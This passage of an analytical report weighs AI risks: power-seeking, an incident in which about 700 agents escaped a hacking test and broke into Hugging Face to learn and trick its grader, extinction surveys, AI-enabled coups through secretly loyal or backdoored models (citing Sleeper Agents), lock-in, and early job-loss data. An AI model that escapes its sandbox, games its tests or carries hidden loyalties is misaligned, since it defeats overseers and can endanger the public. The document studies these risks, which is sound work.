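The best reply to Thorstad is that Carlsmith's power-seeking link requires only some systems to behave this way, not a wide range of them. Suppose companies release 1,000 different systems, each with an independent 0.5% chance of seeking catastrophic amounts of power. The chance that at least one does is over 99%. But a lone power-seeking system would face 999 others that still worked for humans, so the reply raises the probability of power-seeking while lowering the probability that it leads to disempowerment. In practice the systems would not be independent, because companies use similar methods and run many copies of the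 same model. A flaw might therefore appear in none of them or, more dangerously, in a great many at once.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known real case is the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of a hacking test. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and a Czech report. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test graded them and then trick it.

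The agents broke into a real company to get a better mark, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The incident also shows that isolation can fail, and that hundreds of agents can work together on something their developers never intended. It weakens Thorstad's comparison with the bank robber, since the break-in was rather like a robbery. About 500 agents did not join in, although they may not have held back on principle.

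The break-in doesn't show that the agents wanted lasting power or would have resisted being shut down. They were trying to do well in a hacking test, where a break-in is less surprising than it would be from an office assistant. The damage was also far less than a trillion dollars. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current systems could not make humanity lose control. Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report was already out by April, so it doesn't take the break-in into account.

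The incident is a reason to raise the chain's estimates for alignment difficulty and power-seeking somewhat. It could raise or lower the estimate for disempowerment. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that lead people to correct the problem, and this looks like one. If companies and governments respond well, the break-in could lower the risk.

### The rogue human

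Many researchers worry less about a rogue AI than about people misusing AI. Lazar and colleagues expected a "rogue human" to do damage before a rogue AI did. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic upheaval, and a smaller share chose misalignment.

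A rogue human with an obedient AI will probably come before a misaligned AI, but may not do as much harm. Most people who want money, revenge or power also want some other people to be alive, and very few want to kill everyone. A criminal with an obedient AI also faces police forces and health agencies with obedient AI of their own, often better than the criminal's. If misalignment is widespread, the defenders' own systems may fail too. The point about defenders is much weaker if only one system is misaligned, because their AI still works.

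The objection holds for some dangers. If an AI could design a deadly virus for its own purposes, a person with an equally capable and obedient AI could try the same thing, and could do the physical work themselves. The two threats could also combine, since a much smarter AI might trick a human into making and releasing a virus, as Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News. Better laboratory controls would help in all these cases, so a funder who pays for them hardly needs to decide whether the person or the AI is the greater threat. That decision matters more for funding alignment work, which does little to stop someone from misusing an AI that obeys perfectly.

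### Would everyone die?

Carlsmith's 5% includes futures in which people survive but no longer hold power, so it is not an estimate of extinction. Estimating the risk of extinction also requires the chance that a takeover kills everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses how hard it would be to kill everyone. Even a disaster that killed billions of people and destroyed every government would not cause extinction unless something also killed the survivors, including those on remote islands.

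The philosopher William MacAskill argues that an AI could keep humans alive with a tiny share of its resources. If it controlled the whole planet, and perhaps later other planets, it could leave humanity a small territory and give up very little. Even without any love for people, it might do this out of slight curiosity or a trace of the values its developers tried to teach it.

Soares takes the opposite view. He told Scripps News that he considers human extinction, "the last human drawing the last breath", the most likely outcome. He and Yudkowsky argue in their book that an AI would have a reason to remove humans, because humans who remained free might build a rival superintelligence. They say it might also use so much of the Earth's energy and material that people could no longer live there. Carlsmith also notes that an AI could destroy humans out of indifference, without hating them.

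MacAskill's argument is strongest for the period after the AI has won. During the struggle, sparing humans could hurt the AI's chances, because they could still fight back or switch machines off. An AI that cares nothing for people has no reason to make even a tiny sacrifice for them. An AI could also kill billions while taking control and then let the rest live. The argument is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than takeover, but not to treat the risk of extinction as negligible.

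If half of all takeovers ended in extinction, Carlsmith's original 5% estimate would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction and 205 million expected deaths. If one in ten did, the chance would be 0.5%, with 41 million expected deaths. Both death tolls leave out people who die in takeovers that others survive. How much weight to give those takeovers depends partly on how much future generations count.

### What forecasters and researchers estimate

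The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was an early attempt to collect careful forecasts. Its participants included specialists and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of predicting events over months or a few years. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists, and months of argument did little to close the gap. The tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared, so its estimates are mainly of historical interest.

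AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed AI researchers about the danger in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to SMARTmania, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, giving a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

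In the 2023 round, this question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes takeovers that people survive. Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". This overstates the researchers' estimate, which also counted those takeovers.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in one round of the surveys and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen or what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. Both points are reasonable, because answers to vague questions can show that many researchers are worried but can't establish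 a precise probability of extinction.

Asking language models to estimate the risk doesn't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models AI Impacts' question and got a median answer of 10.0%. Their answers varied far less than researchers' did, but according to the paper, the models are probably echoing their training data, including published polls of experts.

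By contrast, *Nature* reported on 21 April 2026 that about 3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry (Intelligibberish, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, 2026). The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, who emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, while 7.1% mentioned jobs, 3.9% concentrated power, 1.4% energy and resources, and 1.3% the environment.

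The 3.4% is a share of people, not a probability of extinction. A researcher could believe in a 10% chance of extinction and still write "jobs", because job loss seems closer or more certain. The category is also narrow. O'Donovan and colleagues counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The four categories add up to 10.4%, nearly as much as malicious use, though the true total may be lower because an answer could fall into more than one category. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a post about the same survey, says that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". The figure is still good evidence that most AI researchers in mid-2024 thought first of something else.

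The most recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which describes a survey of experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress by 2030 is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

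| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | What they estimated or named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters; AI specialists | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Medians of 0.38% and 3% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 3,718 AI researchers | Their one main worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
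| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the gap between estimates comes from people estimating different outcomes. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress, and that category is still much broader than extinction.

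The date and the assumed pace of AI progress matter just as much. In the same survey, the panel put the chance of that larger catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow and at 10% by 2100 if it is rapid, a 125-fold difference. Quoting either figure without its date and scenario can make the experts seem much less or much more worried than they are.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. The campaign group Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies, and SMARTmania reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which is in line with Hubinger's estimate. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative. The larger surveys have a milder version of this problem, since only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted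 replied, and researchers with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

People still disagree widely when asked exactly the same question. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, from advanced AI before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it low, and some said that nobody knew enough to give a number. Better wording won't settle this disagreement, which is probably mostly about how hard alignment is and whether humans would regain control after the first serious failures.

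Anyone ranking misalignment by expected deaths should therefore start from an estimate of the chance of extinction rather than AI Impacts' 10%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would mean 31 million expected deaths among today's population, and the specialists' 3% would mean 246 million. Both estimates are old, but anyone who ranks misalignment below a harm with one million expected deaths has to argue that the chance of extinction is below about 0.012%, roughly a thirtieth of the superforecasters' estimate.

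## Estimating the risk that a few people seize lasting power

AI that always obeys can still do enormous harm if it obeys the wrong people, and the estimates of AI takeover risk don't include this danger.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to obey them. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist, took Berlin with a few thousand troops and declared himself chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers across the country went on strike, and he gave up within a week. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them deliberately carried out their orders slowly, and the lawmakers voted to end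 martial law within hours.

Obedient AI could remove this check through a series of ordinary purchases. An army buys drones and robots to spare soldiers' lives, a tax office replaces its clerks with cheaper software, and the police use AI to read reports that officers don't have time to read. People could make all of these decisions without bad motives. But a president who wanted to ignore an election would then no longer have to persuade generals, colonels and young, frightened soldiers to go along. Strikes would also lose most of their force, because machines could do the strikers' jobs.

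A robot-assisted coup could become possible well before machines can do every military job. A few thousand robots acting together might take a capital if human soldiers elsewhere were confused or cut off from their commanders. But no army today could replace its infantry with robots, and anyone who expects robotics to improve slowly has good reason to think such a coup is some way off.

Past coups are a poor guide to the probability that a few people will use AI to seize lasting power. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, but very few took place in rich, long-established democracies. If those democracies were safe partly because their soldiers and officials would have refused to take part, we can learn little from their record about a country where machines do those jobs.

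### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy, and describes three routes.

The most obvious way for a few people to seize power is for a head of state or military commander to replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Other officials may see this happening, but each round of replacements leaves fewer of them in a position to object.

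A coup could also start inside the company that builds the AI. Someone there could train the models to be secretly loyal to that person, and customers could then install the models in an army or a ministry without knowing about the loyalty.

The remaining route is exclusive access. Suppose one AI project has far better systems than everyone else, and a few of its leaders can use them unobserved. Those leaders could put the equivalent of a million brilliant strategists, hackers and weapons designers to work, and build up their power until they could take over the state.

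| Route | Who might try it | Who could still stop it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to an institution's head | A president or a general | Courts, legislators and the humans still in the ranks | AI that refuses illegal orders, whoever gives them |
| Hidden loyalties | Someone who controls a model's training | Auditors, and buyers with more than one supplier | Independent inspection of models and how developers train them |
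| Exclusive access | Leaders of an AI project, or officials close to it | Rival developers, and colleagues who can see what the leaders do | Sharing the strongest systems among several institutions |

Hidden loyalties are the least familiar route to seizing power, so an invented example may help. Suppose that AI systems do most of the research at a large AI company, and the chief executive tells them to make the next model secretly put the chief executive's interests above everyone else's. If human engineers did the work, fifty people might have to keep the secret, but with AI doing it, the plan might need only three. If each person independently had a 5% chance of leaking the plan, the chance of a leak would be 92% with fifty people and 14% with three.

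The model then has to pass its safety tests. It can behave perfectly in all of them if the loyalty affects its behaviour only in circumstances that the testers don't know to look for. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment led by Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction above 10%, makes this step more believable. His team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In the largest models, the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. A fixed response to a date is much simpler than a loyalty that has to guide a coup, but the experiment is good evidence that ordinary safety training can fail to remove a planted behaviour.

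Next, the army buys the model to fly drones, plan supplies and sort messages. The model also helps to design its successors and passes the loyalty on to them, so upgrading doesn't remove it. After a disputed election, the chief executive gives a signal. Drones surround the parliament, and commanders elsewhere receive false orders or none. By the time the human units work out what has happened, the new government controls the communications and most of the heavy weapons.

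This plan could fail at any stage. An engineer might notice strange training data and call a journalist. The army might buy its drones from one company and its communications from another, so the compromised drones would face systems that the generals still controlled. The plan also requires manufacturing thousands of armed robots, which is much harder to hide than a change to a model's training.

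### Why such a regime might last

A coup is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers from it. Dictators have usually fallen. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as officers and ministers removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. A ruler whose officers and ministers were all obedient AI systems would no longer face removal by insiders, the most common threat.

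Uprisings would also become harder. East Germany's secret police had roughly 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers for 16 million people, and still could not follow every conversation. AI could monitor all those conversations at once and pick out the few people starting to organise.

Succession also limits how long a ruler's aims last. Mao's successors abandoned much of his economic programme within a few years of his death, and rulers today can do little to prevent the same thing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could change this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental work at least as well as people.) An AI system could store a detailed account of what the ruler wanted and apply it to new situations after the ruler's death. The regime could keep identical copies of the system in many places, compare them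 regularly and repair any that had changed. If later officials disagreed about what the founder would have wanted, they could start up an original copy and ask it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution built this way could pursue the same aims for millions of years, provided it was first strong enough to defend itself against everyone else.

The argument is still speculative. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*. Finnveden and colleagues have since explained the mechanism in far more detail, but nobody can test by observation whether an institution would last a million years.

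The condition about defence is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because a dictator who takes one country still has to deal with all the others. Rendall and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much a lead in AI would help. Some analysts fear that it would let one state find and destroy its rivals' nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon replies that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures, and others expect spies to steal whatever gave the leading state its advantage. If these sceptics are right, a coup in one country could be a disaster for its citizens while most of humanity stayed free.

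But rivals don't guarantee freedom, since several dictators with obedient AI could divide the world among themselves. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's work on lock-in, asked whether values would stay fixed if several AI-run institutions with conflicting values had to deal with one another. They might well not, because the institutions could fight, bargain or merge and end up with a world that none of their founders wanted, but ordinary people would still have no power.

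Later inventions could also bring the regime down, just as cannon made many castles useless. A regime could ban research that threatened it, but if it had rivals, the ban would make it fall behind them, so this objection is strongest in a divided world.

A more general objection, which MacAskill discusses in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), is that the effects of almost everything people do "wash out" over a long enough time, though extinction may be an exception. This is a sensible starting point, since nobody now lives under the laws of Hammurabi. MacAskill replies that AI could soon bring several new ways for a political order to persist, in quick succession. One is the settlement of other star systems, because whoever received them first would strongly influence who held them later. He puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, begins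 within ten years at more than one in three.

In the past, the effects of political acts have faded largely because rulers died, successors changed course and rivals interfered. AI could plausibly remove the first two causes, but eliminating every rival is much harder. A dictatorship that lasts two centuries in one country therefore seems far more likely than a permanent global one.

### How alignment changes the odds

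People who plan a coup with AI need it to do what they want. If it has other goals, they may be giving military power to a system that will turn on them. Aligning AI therefore makes an AI takeover less likely, but humans could still use aligned AI to seize power.

According to Wyrick's (2025) summary in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, the philosopher Simon Friederich argues that if AI far exceeds human intelligence and reliably does what its operators want, those operators gain near-absolute power. He therefore wants liberal democracies to develop AI that is part of their institutions and subservient to no operator. That could prevent a dictatorship, but it may be impossible to correct an AI that nobody commands. A more modest solution is AI that follows its users' instructions within the law and refuses to help anyone overthrow the legal order. Refusing wouldn't make such a system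 misaligned, because its developers intended the refusal.

The tree below shows how the two risks are related. All its figures are illustrative, and it starts from the assumption that AI can already run an army and a government.

```
Does the AI reliably obey?
├─ Yes (80%)
│  ├─ A small group seizes power (10%)
│  │  ├─ It rules the whole world for good (20%) ........ 1.6%
│  │  └─ It falls, or never rules the whole world (80%) . 6.4%
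│  └─ Nobody seizes power (90%) ......................... 72%
└─ No (20%)
   ├─ AI takes over (30%) ............................... 6%
   └─ Humans keep control (70%) ......................... 14%
```

In this tree, AI takeover is almost four times as likely as permanent rule by a small group. If alignment research raises the chance of obedience from 80% to 95%, the chance of an AI takeover falls from 6% to 1.5%, while the chance of permanent rule by a small group rises from 1.6% to 1.9% and becomes the larger of the two. Alignment research is still very worthwhile, because the combined risk falls from 7.6% to 3.4%. With these figures, the order changes once the chance of obedience passes about 94%. Two people who agree about politics could therefore rank the dangers differently because one is more optimistic about alignment.

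The order also depends on how harm is measured. Suppose every seizure of power, permanent or not, killed 50 million people, roughly the toll some historians attribute to Mao's rule. At 80% obedience, the expected loss would be 4 million lives. If half of all AI takeovers ended in extinction, the expected loss from them would be 246 million lives. Misalignment would therefore rank far ahead by deaths among people alive today, but the two risks would be much closer for someone who cares mainly about permanent loss of freedom.

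The tree leaves out how a human coup attempt could help misaligned AI seize power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that such an attempt could make an AI takeover very easy, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could hardly use other people to supervise it. Suppose that plotters attempt a coup in a fifth of the cases where the AI doesn't really obey, and that each attempt doubles the chance of an AI takeover from 30% to 60%. The overall chance of an AI takeover then rises from 6% to 7.2%. In that case, preventing coups would reduce both risks. Better methods for finding hidden goals in a model would also reduce both, since an auditor could use them to look for both secret loyalties and unintended goals.

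### What people have estimated

There seems to be no careful published estimate of the chance that a small group will use AI to seize power and keep it permanently. The Delphi panel's 18% estimate for power centralization also includes unequal markets and only covers the period to 2030. Carlsmith's estimates are for a different risk, that AI will seek power in ways nobody intended.

The closest figure is older and isn't specific to AI. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, that would be about 0.5% a century. But if AI is the main thing that could make such a government possible, most of the risk would fall in the period when AI becomes powerful enough.

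Researchers have run surveys and forecasting tournaments on misalignment for a decade, so there are many published estimates of that risk and almost none of the risk of a lasting coup. The difference reflects which questions researchers chose to ask more than how dangerous a coup is, but readers can easily mistake the lack of an estimate for a low one.

### Have the existing checks worked?

Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, but recent disputes give some idea of who can say no to the people in charge of advanced AI.

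In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its non-profit parent's control of the company. Former employees and civic groups objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal powers over the arrangement, held talks with the company. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and that October it completed a different restructuring. Public officials changed the plan, but formal control may not mean much in a crisis. When the non-profit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

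A dispute in early 2026 bears more directly on the danger of a coup. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures at issue in the case before her.

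A company was therefore able to refuse a government, and a court gave it some protection. But OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, but a government that wanted no limits could keep looking until it found a supplier that agreed. One firm's refusal is a weak safeguard unless the other firms refuse too or the law requires them to.

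These cases are modestly reassuring about today's institutions but less so about the future, because all the resistance came from people, including staff who could resign and a judge whose orders other people carried out. Obedient AI could replace the staff and let a leader ignore the judge.

### Zuckerberg's case for wide distribution

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, considers corporate control "the biggest risk of AI", ahead of rogue agents and mass unemployment, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Week's *Meta*. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, he rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, read this as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic.

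Mark Zuckerberg's remedy is to give everyone superintelligence. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction. Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'* reports that he compares AI to a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now.

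This is a reasonable answer to the danger of exclusive access. A small group can't easily outwit a country whose newspapers, opposition parties and courts have equally good AI. It does much less against a president with a loyal robot army, because citizens' AI assistants can't physically stop it. Equally good lawyers also can't make a trial fair if one side controls the judge. And access under Zuckerberg's plan wouldn't be equal, since a rich company could buy enough computing power to run a million agents while a citizen runs one.

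The plan could make hidden loyalties more dangerous. If billions of people relied on agents from Meta, anyone who secretly controlled those agents would have enormous influence. Zuckerberg promises that even Meta won't be able to read users' data, but an agent that keeps data private can still be disloyal to its user. Publishing models so that outsiders can inspect them would help more, and Free Press Journal reports that Meta intends to resume releasing some open-source models.

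Wide distribution would also give criminals powerful tools. Zuckerberg argues that restricting AI's capabilities to prevent misuse pushes the world towards centralisation, and he would rather regulate the physical production of harmful materials. That makes sense for a virus, which somebody has to manufacture, but a cyberattack needs no materials. He also proposes that AI companies share unfinished models with the government so officials can strengthen critical infrastructure. This could improve security, but unless courts and legislators could see how officials used the models, it would give the executive branch some of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

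Much of the criticism concerned Zuckerberg himself. The Week quotes Dave Lee of Bloomberg, who wrote that Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one. Will Oremus of The Atlantic found it odd that a man who single-handedly runs a $1.5 trillion company presents himself as a critic of corporate power. Gazetteer SF's *Asshole shrugged* adds that Meta is spending more than $65 million to fight state regulation of AI. By contrast, Adam Thierer of National Review welcomed a more optimistic view and argued that not all AI is dangerous enough to justify keeping it closed.

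Zuckerberg could be right about centralisation even though Meta would profit if everyone used its agents. His control of Meta is a better reason to doubt him. According to Free Press Journal, he said Meta's board would gain the authority to approve safety criteria for new models and review whether the company meets them. But he controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect the board, so he could replace directors who refused him.

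## Estimating the harm from job loss and human redundancy

Some people who worry about AI and labour fear unemployment, lower wages and inequality. Others fear that people will lose political power once nobody needs their work, because states and companies serve people partly in return for what they contribute. Mass unemployment can happen without this loss of power. In the 1930s millions of Americans lost their jobs but could still strike and vote, and they won unemployment insurance and state pensions. People could also lose power without becoming poor, if machines did all the work and everyone lived comfortably on a state income that the government could stop at any time.

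### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from US payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It divided occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could take over.

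Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Relative to November 2022 levels, young workers' employment was therefore about 19% lower in the exposed jobs than in the rest, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

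The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. It appears mostly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Employment is flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. One possible reason for the gap is that AI is good at written knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate offers, and worse at what people learn from years of practice.

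*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, found something similar in government records. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. When they compared only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young people's employment did 18 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points once they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, which could be due to chance, once they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. The adjustment for education is hard to interpret because jobs for graduates may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, but they are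 also the jobs AI can do best, so the adjustment may remove some of AI's effect.

### Is remote work to blame instead?

Working from home could also make employers less willing to hire beginners. Trainees are harder to supervise over video calls and can't learn from colleagues sitting nearby. Lambert and Schindler tested this explanation in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

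Lambert and Schindler had difficulty separating the effects of AI and remote work because both affect largely the same people. A software developer can work from home and hand tasks to a language model, while an electrician can do neither very well. When they looked at each factor separately, each seemed to reduce the share of new hires going to juniors by about 5 percentage points. When they estimated the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often until they could not distinguish it from zero. They also found that firms whose job advertisements offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors in the following years.

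Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the start of the relative decline in junior hiring to early 2022, several months before anyone could use ChatGPT, which supports the remote-work explanation. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening until mid-2026, long after the shift to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted their figures using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and the 18-point difference fell only to 15. The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Brynjolfsson's team counted young employees in the United States, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires in four countries, with data ending in 2025.

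Both explanations could be partly right. When an employer breaks a junior job into written tasks that someone can do from home, those tasks also become easier to give to a machine.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment instead. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, for June, July and August 2026, because 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for any effect to show. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

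This doesn't contradict the 19% gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café isn't counted as a programmer in the payroll data, but isn't unemployed either. They may still earn less for years, since many studies have found lasting losses among people who start work in a bad market. The household survey also covers far fewer people than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest effect on a small group.

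The evidence on firms and wages is also mixed. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it. Successful firms may have had more money for both AI and new staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay. Lambert and Schindler cite a study of Danish workers that found almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, but also one that found starting pay for junior jobs fell by 6.3% in firms exposed to AI.

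### How large the harm is now

The US economy shows no overall jobs crisis. In November 2026 employers cut 6,000 jobs and unemployment fell to 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers had added an average of 70,000 jobs a month during the year, up from 9,700 in 2025 but well below the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024. Some of the weakness comes from retirements and tighter immigration rules, which have left fewer people looking for work. Spending on AI has created jobs in factories and construction. Hourly wages rose by 3% in a year, the smallest gain in almost six years.

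The unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports 6.9 million unemployed people and another 5.5 million outside the labour force who want a job. Counting both groups would raise the rate to about 7%, though the second group shrank by more than half a million during the month.

Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap among young workers, the loss would be small relative to the whole labour market. The two most exposed groups held 57% of the jobs in that age band in 2022, and employment in them is 21 points lower than if it had kept pace. The shortfall is therefore about 12% of the age band's jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2% of all jobs. If the same share applied to the roughly 164 million Americans in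 work, it would amount to about two million jobs. This estimate is high, because the sample contains more exposed jobs than the country does and many of the young people who missed out found other work.

### What a severe scenario would require

Jacobs reports in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that US unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years. With today's labour force, 10% would mean about 17 million unemployed people and 20% about 34 million. For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 240,000 a month from November 2026. Reaching 20% would take a rise of about 650,000 a month. The United States lost jobs at roughly that rate in the worst part of the 2008–09 recession, but only for about six months.

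For that to happen, AI would have to do most of the work in several large occupations, employers would have to adopt it within a few years, and the people who lost their jobs would have to find no other work. Employers would also have to start dismissing experienced staff in large numbers, whereas so far they have mainly stopped hiring beginners. But the data are a poor guide to 2030 because AI is improving quickly. A company that uses AI today to avoid hiring a junior accountant may use a better system in two years to replace the senior one.

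The speed of job loss matters as much as its size. Jacobs also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace 6 to 7% of US workers, probably with only temporary effects. The midpoint is about 10.6 million people. Suppose each takes six months to find another job. If the losses are spread over ten years, about half a million extra people are out of work at any time. If the losses all come within two years, that number rises to about 2.7 million, and finding a job in six months becomes much harder.

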